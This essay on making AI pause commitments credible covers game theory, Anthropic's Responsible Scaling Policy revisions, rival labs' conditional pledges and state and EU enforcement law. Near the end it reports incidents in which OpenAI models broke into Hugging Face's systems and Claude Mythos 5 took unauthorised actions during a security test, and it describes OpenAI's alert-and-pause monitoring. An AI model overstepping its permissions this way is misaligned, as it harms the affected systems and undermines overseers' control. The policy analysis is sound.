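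Ordinary assurances would fail for two reasons. The power-shift problem is that the promise has to hold when the promiser is far stronger than it is today. A financial penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The type-shift problem is that new leaders may take over, or power may change the current ones. A rival could believe the current president and still fear the next one.

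In their model of the type-shift problem, a rival that would lose c by fighting a preventive war and V by being exploited holds back only if the chance of an aggressive turn is no more than c/V. If c is 20 and V is 200, the rival will tolerate at most a 10% chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive. That standard is hard to meet for a promise that has to last through several elections.

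Patell and Guest look at four kinds of cost that a government might take on to make its promise more believable:

| Method | When the government pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No |
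| Installment cost | In the future, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the assets are valuable enough |

A large sacrifice can fail to prove good intentions. Suppose the United States would lose 50 from a preventive war. An aggressive government would gain 100 from exploiting its advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would give up as much as 50 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would give up as much as 150, because it would also get the chance to dominate its rivals. An aggressive government would therefore make any sacrifice a restrained one would, so the rival would learn nothing about the government's intentions from seeing the sacrifice.

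A government can instead tie its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government has no reason to break it, so the rival can rely on the promise even though it still can't tell which kind of government it is dealing with.

A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country benefits. Foreign governments may no longer be able to punish anyone. Patell and Guest think a damaged reputation would still be a penalty, but probably not a large enough one.

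A promise backed by assets held by a third party, or in escrow, doesn't rely on voters. But if the United States gets its assets back after five years, it can wait five years and then break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States permanently keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked someone. For this to work, the host would have to act before the United States took the chips back by force, and the chips would have to remain valuable after AI had transformed the economy. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such a loss of control today.

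They argue, more hopefully, that a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. In the example with costs of 20 and 200, a rival that sees only a 50% chance of AI providing a decisive advantage can tolerate a 20% chance of an aggressive turn instead of 10%. It may also expect to catch up later, so the promise might only need to hold for a few years. Several modest measures together might then be enough, even if none would reassure a rival that expected the worst.

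### Removing the ability to break a promise

Schelling gives the example of two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes. If neither trusts the other, they may have to make the island useless. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure" for cases like this, where a government removes its own ability to break a promise. In Fearon's analysis, a rising state might do this because it may benefit from limiting its own strength if that prevents a war.

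Foreclosure has a major advantage over other promises because a verifier can inspect something that exists today. For AI, the government might build only systems that lack certain dangerous abilities or refuse to use them for conquest. Physical limits on chips are another form of foreclosure.

Patell and Guest find serious problems with relying on the AI systems themselves to refuse prohibited work. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals easily. A system that never designed a weapon could still produce research that someone else turned into one, or help build a successor without the restrictions. The rival would also have to be confident that no unrestricted system was hidden elsewhere, which is again a problem of completeness.

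Even if an inspector confirms that a particular system is restricted, the government may still be able to break its promise. The promise is much more convincing if the government gives up something it would need years to replace.

### Repeated dealings

Schelling argues that many agreements are enforceable because each side values future deals more than what it could gain by cheating once.

Suppose two governments each gain 10 a year from pausing together instead of racing, and either could gain 50 by cheating once. If one cheats, cooperation ends for good. When there is a 90% chance each year that the relationship will continue, the expected value of future cooperation is:

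10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90

That is more than 50, so both governments keep the agreement. If the chance of continuing is only 80%, the future is worth 40 and cheating is the better choice. People who expect to meet often enough can sustain cooperation without anyone to enforce it, a general result that game theorists call the folk theorem.

Schelling also describes how to turn a single exchange into a repeated one. Suppose two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever goes first risks a million dollars on the other's honesty. If they take turns giving $1,000, neither risks more than $1,000 at a time. Governments could similarly agree to a series of short pauses, starting each one after inspectors had checked the last. This would let them build trust without promising ten years of restraint at the start.

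*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objects that the race to superintelligence has an irreversible end. A government that won outright would no longer need its rival's cooperation, so losing that cooperation wouldn't hurt it. Fearon makes a similar point with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet every day doesn't deter them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

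This objection is strong, but the essay overstates it by claiming that cooperation requires some chance of the game lasting forever. In the example with a 90% chance of continuing each year, the relationship is certain to end eventually, yet cooperation is still worthwhile. A decisive lead is a problem because it lets the side that cheats choose when the game ends and gain from ending it. Dividing the agreement into short instalments doesn't prevent this if the last instalment is large enough to win everything.

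It is uncertain whether any lead would be that decisive. Patell and Guest point out that the winner would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept. If the loser still had working nuclear weapons, the two countries would have to keep dealing with each other. Repeated dealings are also more useful early on, when a single violation brings only a small advantage. This is a reason to start with a limit well below the most dangerous systems, rather than wait until one more training run might settle the contest.

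### If the winner may lose too

People who consider a pause hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that this description is wrong if the winner is sufficiently likely to lose control of its AI.

In the essay's basic model, nothing happens if both sides pause. If only one races, it gets there first. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. The winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount, unless the winner's AI escapes control, in which case both lose D. Call the chance of this q. If the other side pauses, racing is worse than pausing when:

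q > W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%. Setting W at 100 and D at 900 gives one country the following results:

| Chance of losing control | Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −140 |
| 5% | Race | 50 | −45 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −260 |
| 20% | Race | −100 | −180 |

At 5%, a country does better by racing whether its rival pauses or races, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a country prefers to pause if its rival pauses, but to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each will go after the stag if confident that the other will too.

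According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, have each put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. If they also think disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer a mutual pause to winning the race. This argument seems right, if limited, and it shows that competition alone doesn't rule out a pause.

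But each side still has to believe that the other will pause. With a 20% risk of disaster, pausing is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below about 56%. With an 11% risk, that limit falls to about 10%, so even mild suspicion could restart the race.

Fearon doubts that two states in a stag hunt would have much trouble cooperating, because they could talk to each other. Talking would work if each knew what the other believed. But a government that privately put the risk at 5% would benefit from claiming to believe it was 20%, persuading its rival to pause, and then racing. The rival couldn't distinguish that claim from an honest one by talk alone. Fearon's own essay concludes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

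The risk could also change during the pause. Many people want a pause so that researchers have time to make advanced AI safer. If the researchers cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and governments are again tempted to race. A comment on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes this point while defending a pause. The governments would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to end the pause.

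### Someone must be willing to punish

An audit can find a violation, but someone still has to act on it. After North Korea was caught in a false declaration, for example, other governments still had to decide how to respond.

A threat to punish violations is also a promise, and it may be no easier to believe than the promise of restraint. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and military action could be far worse. Schelling notes that once the forbidden act has taken place, the threat has failed to deter it and there is little reason left to carry it out. Both sides may then prefer to agree that the rules were unclear and nothing serious happened.

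The compliance model should account for doubt about whether the penalty will be imposed. If cheating has an 80% chance of being detected and the penalty is 150, the expected penalty is 120, enough to deter a gain of 100. But if the cheat thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will impose the penalty after detection, the expected penalty falls to 60, which is too low to deter it.

Schelling recommends precise rules about visible acts, with small penalties for small violations. A donor's threat to reduce aid a little after each misuse, for example, is easier to believe than a threat to cut it off entirely. For AI, this suggests penalising an undeclared shipment of chips or a blocked inspection, instead of waiting for proof that a forbidden training run has been completed. Penalising these violations also lets the other parties show, before the stakes become enormous, that they will act.

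Governments can also make punishment the default. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Punishment then doesn't require a majority vote, though a participant still has to report the breach and countries still have to apply the sanctions.

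All of this takes money and political effort. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that how much a government will spend on verification is limited by how much it gains from cooperating instead of racing. A government that thinks a pause is only slightly better than a race will not fund many inspectors, and its rivals have good reason to doubt that it would take on the much greater burden of punishing a violation.

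## Thresholds and conditional pledges made by AI companies

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more capable AI models whenever it couldn't meet its own safety standards for them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. No government had required the promise or could enforce it, so the episode shows that a company can abandon a voluntary promise of restraint once keeping it looks too burdensome.

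The promise was the centre of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of its kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The frameworks were also a model for laws such as California's SB 53.

### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic (2023) based its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a level of model ability with the precautions it required. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic would have to tighten its security before training such a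 model, and could release it only after experts had tried and failed to misuse it. The company would pause if it became able to build models before it could take the precautions they required.

To be able to stop in time, Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute, and to repeat the tests every three months to catch later improvements. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, it would grow sixfold in about six months.

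Anthropic pledged to pause training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the precautions were ready. If it found that the model was close to the next level, it would not resume training until the precautions were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

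But Anthropic could also conclude from the investigation that the test had been too sensitive, write a new one and carry on. Sometimes that would be the right decision, since the tests were new and deliberately cautious, but the company making it stood to lose money from a pause.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 precautions, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick on these subjects without something very like the RSP (Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). However, these precautions were affordable, and Anthropic never had to pause to put them in place.

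### How the escape clause grew

Anthropic's 2023 policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. A footnote added that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to do the same.

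The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception, which remained in the May 2025 version. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent protection, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. In that case, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

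An ordinary competitor could therefore release Anthropic from its promise, where previously it would have taken something like a rogue state. Williams and Freund conclude that all the policy's commitments had become conditional in principle. But the condition was in a footnote while the promise to pause remained in the main text, and many readers still thought the pause was unconditional.

Anthropic could also amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. In Schelling's terms, the company had made a bet with itself, because it could release itself from the commitment.

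### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group. For example, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights of a model that could automate AI research, but it no longer promises to achieve this alone.

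Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections but dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It replaced that promise with Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are "not hard commitments". The company will publicly grade its own progress towards these goals.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but they hadn't. Second, it had hoped that evidence from the thresholds would persuade governments to act, but they had acted slowly, and the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report from the think tank RAND, which found that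 security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first RSP, but Anthropic had no assurance that they would stop if it did. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes an interview in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that a developer that paused alone would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research, while the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

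Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. The promise had been relatively easy to keep in 2023 and was about to become very hard to keep, which is when the theory of commitment problems predicts that a promise will fail. Karnofsky denies that any sudden alarm about current models prompted the change and says that the effort to rewrite the policy began in February 2025. Both accounts can be true, since a company can revise a promise for carefully considered reasons and still be unable to bind itself.

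### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change before crossing the threshold that would have required it to pause. Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision on its merits, because rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong thing. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

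The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this impression makes the change a broken promise (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once scolded a critic for missing the conditions for a pause, which he said were "very clear" in the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees said that the RSP bound the company. People relied partly on such assurances when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Hubinger has since replied that his comment was about what the policy's conditions were, not whether they would ever change.

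Even these critics mostly don't think Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, but still wants the company held to account for making the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change early instead of quietly ignoring the policy later.

Under the escape clause in the 2024 wording, Anthropic could lower its safeguards after a less careful rival had reached a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that the company is now prepared to cross a threshold first. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal, from starting with strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals didn't match them to starting with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The change went well beyond using an exception that Anthropic had already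 published, so the critics' charge seems fair, even if the new policy is more honest than the old one had become.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first and became more positive. They consider what Anthropic could have done on reaching a threshold without the required safeguards. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and explained why, which they think was the best option.

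They still see a real loss. A company that broke a promise to pause would have faced public outrage and perhaps regulators, and one that kept it would have signaled, at its own expense, that the danger was serious. If a company instead reports that the risk is too high but releases the model anyway, the report is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency. But they never thought a pause very likely, so they consider the loss smaller than others do.

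### From promises to reports

In a Risk Report, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protections it has. It also explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover released models and some that only Anthropic's staff can use. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

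These are mostly claims about things that already exist. An auditor with access to a model could repeat the tests in a report and check whether the results matched. The old pledge described what the company would do in a situation it had not yet faced. Even where a Risk Report describes future safeguards, Anthropic promises either to follow the description or to report noteworthy departures from it, so it has replaced part of its promise of restraint with a promise to say what it did.

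For now, outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own models and decides what to redact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and Anthropic's leaders or trustees judge that the public version leaves out important information. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold therefore needs no outside review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

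As written, the rules for a full review look reasonably strong. The reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they publish their disagreements. Karnofsky says the company is already trying out such reviews but hesitates to require them sooner, because few organisations have both the expertise and the independence. Anthropic would also find it hard to publicly rebut a reviewer who reached an unfair conclusion from secret evidence. A separate yearly review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

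Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Another change to the AI research threshold; fewer staff see completely unredacted reports |

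The April changes gave the Trust real power over outside review. In July, however, Anthropic weakened its commitment to share unredacted reports with staff, from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. That is still a large group of people who could notice a false statement and report it.

Self-reporting can reveal failures. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy, where it admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised sixfold margin. A company that publishes small lapses deserves some credit, but these admissions don't show whether it would be as frank about a lapse that threatened a major release.

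### Why thresholds are hard to write in advance

Anthropic has found its thresholds for biological weapons the hardest to test. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is clearly low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because a person who gets good answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

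Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for cases where a company can't rule out a danger but has no compelling evidence that it is real. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule the danger out, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence. A cautious company can add a filter on that basis, but it would have a much harder time persuading rivals and governments to stop work. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look as if it were crying wolf.

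Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a threshold can become hard to apply as worded. Under the May 2025 policy, a model would cross the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single threshold, close to the old higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

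Readers then asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which may not have the same effect. Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress. Under the July 2026 wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

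Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI's help keeps it at ninefold. AI would be doing an enormous amount of the work, but the overall rate would not have changed. Anthropic decided in July that a case like this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might continue without speeding up. The choice is defensible, but few people would have guessed it from the February wording. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

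A company also has a reason to avoid concluding that it has crossed a threshold if the consequences would hurt it. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track. Under the old policy, the opposite finding would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But his insider account implies that stricter consequences can make the measurement less trustworthy, because people interpreting ambiguous evidence can reach the convenient answer without lying.

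One remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge developers' safety arguments. Another remedy is to make the first consequences mild, so that developers lose little by admitting a warning sign, though mild consequences also restrain them less.

A regulator could avoid most of these arguments by using a compute threshold, which is much easier to measure. The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic used an estimate that better algorithms were worth a 2.8-fold increase in compute each year. That figure describes progress up to about 2024. Even if the pace has not quickened since, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would need about 1.3 × 10^25 after two years:

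10^26 ÷ 2.8² ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

This is only about twice the compute used to train the first large Apertus model. Improvements made after the main training run reduce the compute needed further, and Anthropic informally estimated that they were worth another factor of three a year. If the two effects multiply, the same ability would need about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, around a seventieth of the original amount. A company could then keep a promise to stay below 10^26 FLOP and still build a model far more capable than anyone had in mind when it made the promise.

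Lowering the limit each year would help, but someone would have to estimate the right reduction, and a lower limit would cover many more training runs, including ones that are much easier to hide. Effective compute was an attempt to solve this by measuring ability and compute together. Anthropic called it an open research question, and could account for improvements made after training only by counting the months since the last full set of tests.

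### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's current policy still contains two promises to delay, and a weaker one to improve. All three depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | How good competitors' unreleased models are |
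| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can | How well every one of those competitors is protected |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | How well the safeguard works and what it costs |

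Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if even one close competitor has poor safeguards. Neither applies if Anthropic can't tell whether one does, because the first promise requires clear evidence and the second requires strong evidence. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to, so it is free to continue when it is unsure about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

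Other companies have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if another developer built or released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, and it set no comparable procedure for backing out.

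OpenAI's version is easier to hold the company to, because the public would at least learn that it had relaxed its safeguards. However, all three companies left themselves to judge what their rivals were doing. If auditors could verify each developer's models and safeguards, the conditions in these pledges would be firmer, and a careful company could no longer say it didn't know whether its competitors were being careful too.

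### The pledges of 2026

On 4 June, less than four months after dropping its own promise to pause, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a joint pause. The company's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors, and they wanted a coordinated way to slow down that everyone could verify. The pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

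This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February. A company in a stag hunt can sensibly refuse to pause alone and still want everyone to pause together. But the statement did not resolve the hard parts, including who would confirm that a lab in another country had stopped. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reports that the company planned to discuss the questions involved with policymakers, researchers and other AI firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

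Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* is therefore only partly right to suggest that AI's dependence on massive computing infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor.

Some observers suspected that the call for a pause was publicity, since Anthropic had just confidentially filed to go public. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to test. Anthropic gives up little by supporting a pause that depends on several rivals unless they agree to it, so its statement is weak evidence of what it would do if they did.

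The July employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had much broader support. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The signers asked for a way to make and enforce promises, but did not themselves promise to slow down.

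A series of incidents had prompted the letter. During an internal test, several OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

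Anthropic never paused training under the policy in which it had promised to, but it did pause a few months after removing the promise. Karnofsky had predicted only that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. The summer's pauses don't contradict that, because they were short, covered only some training, and followed visible failures rather than a test score. An actual incident may persuade a company to stop when an ambiguous test would not, but a pause that depends on an incident comes too late to prevent it.

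Outsiders learned of Anthropic's pause from the company after it had happened. Both companies arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents. Such a review can show what the models did and why, but it doesn't confirm that the pauses happened.

| Pledge or action | What the company or signers offered | Condition | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June call | Support for a joint slowdown or pause | Several leading labs in several countries stop on the same terms | Nobody yet; the call was for a verifiable system |
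| The July letter | Support for a way to slow development | The US government helps to build it | Nobody until the mechanism exists |
| The summer pauses | A temporary stop to some training | None announced beforehand; they followed incidents | METR for the incidents; the companies' word for the pauses |
| OpenAI's new monitoring | An automatic pause | Staff can't resolve a safety alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI's own safety and security teams |

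OpenAI's new tools implement a small conditional pledge with an unusually good trigger. They are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Nobody has to decide whether the model has crossed a line described in a policy years earlier, and no executive has to agree to the pause. OpenAI still chooses what sets off an alert, and it could change the rule or switch the system off. An outside auditor with access to the alert logs could at least check afterwards whether the pauses had happened when they should have.

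Anthropic said in its account of the incidents that it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but said the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to develop serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

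## Enforcing false reports and enforcing broken promises

Northgate is a hypothetical American developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. In March 2026 it releases a model, N1, that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Northgate states in its report on N1 that it kept dangerous biology papers out of the training data, as its safety policy required. In fact, its engineers had switched off the filter for those papers during the last stage of training.

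In the same policy, Northgate promises to pause if its next model, N2, could help a novice make a biological weapon before the safeguards are ready. In November Northgate deletes that promise. In December N2 reaches that capability, and the company continues training.

The December decision is probably the more dangerous of the two, but the false report about N1 is much easier to punish.

### The laws in California, New York and Europe

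California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident.

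With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it followed its framework.

New York's RAISE Act will be similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce parts of the Act alongside the Attorney General.

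The EU's AI Act covers training in more detail. Developers of general-purpose models must document the training process, the sources of the data, and the compute, time and energy used. They must publish a summary of the training data and give the rest of the documentation to the European Commission on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

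| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Begins 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 for the stricter duties |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million for the main duties | None |
| Who can investigate | The Attorney General, who can sue; the Act creates no power to inspect | A new state office and the Attorney General | The Commission, which can demand documents and test the model |
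| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's list of required disclosures includes a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its data or compute. A Californian developer could therefore misstate its electricity use without breaking this law, as long as the error didn't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A lie about compute would be more serious if it hid that the law applied. A large developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and claimed 9 × 10^25 would have failed to publish the documents the law requires for the model.

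### Proving that the report was false

To win a case over N1, California's Attorney General would have to show that the statement about the filter was false, that it mattered, and that it concerned catastrophic risk or Northgate's compliance with its framework. Northgate could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

The evidence already exists, unless it has been lost. The training logs record whether the filter was on, and the engineers' messages may show who knew. If Northgate kept its checkpoints, an expert could replay part of the last stage of training. But SB 53 does not generally require companies to keep training records. It only requires a company to keep the information it has redacted from its published documents, and to do so for five years.

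Punishing a false report also requires someone to suspect that it is false. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that its enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering public bodies to check their claims, and notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

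ARI seems more accurate about checking. The Act gives officials no power to enter a data centre or run their own tests on a model. The Attorney General can demand documents in an investigation or a lawsuit, but needs a reason to start one.

That reason is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation. If one of them shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer on the data team who saw the filter switched off might not be in this group and might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

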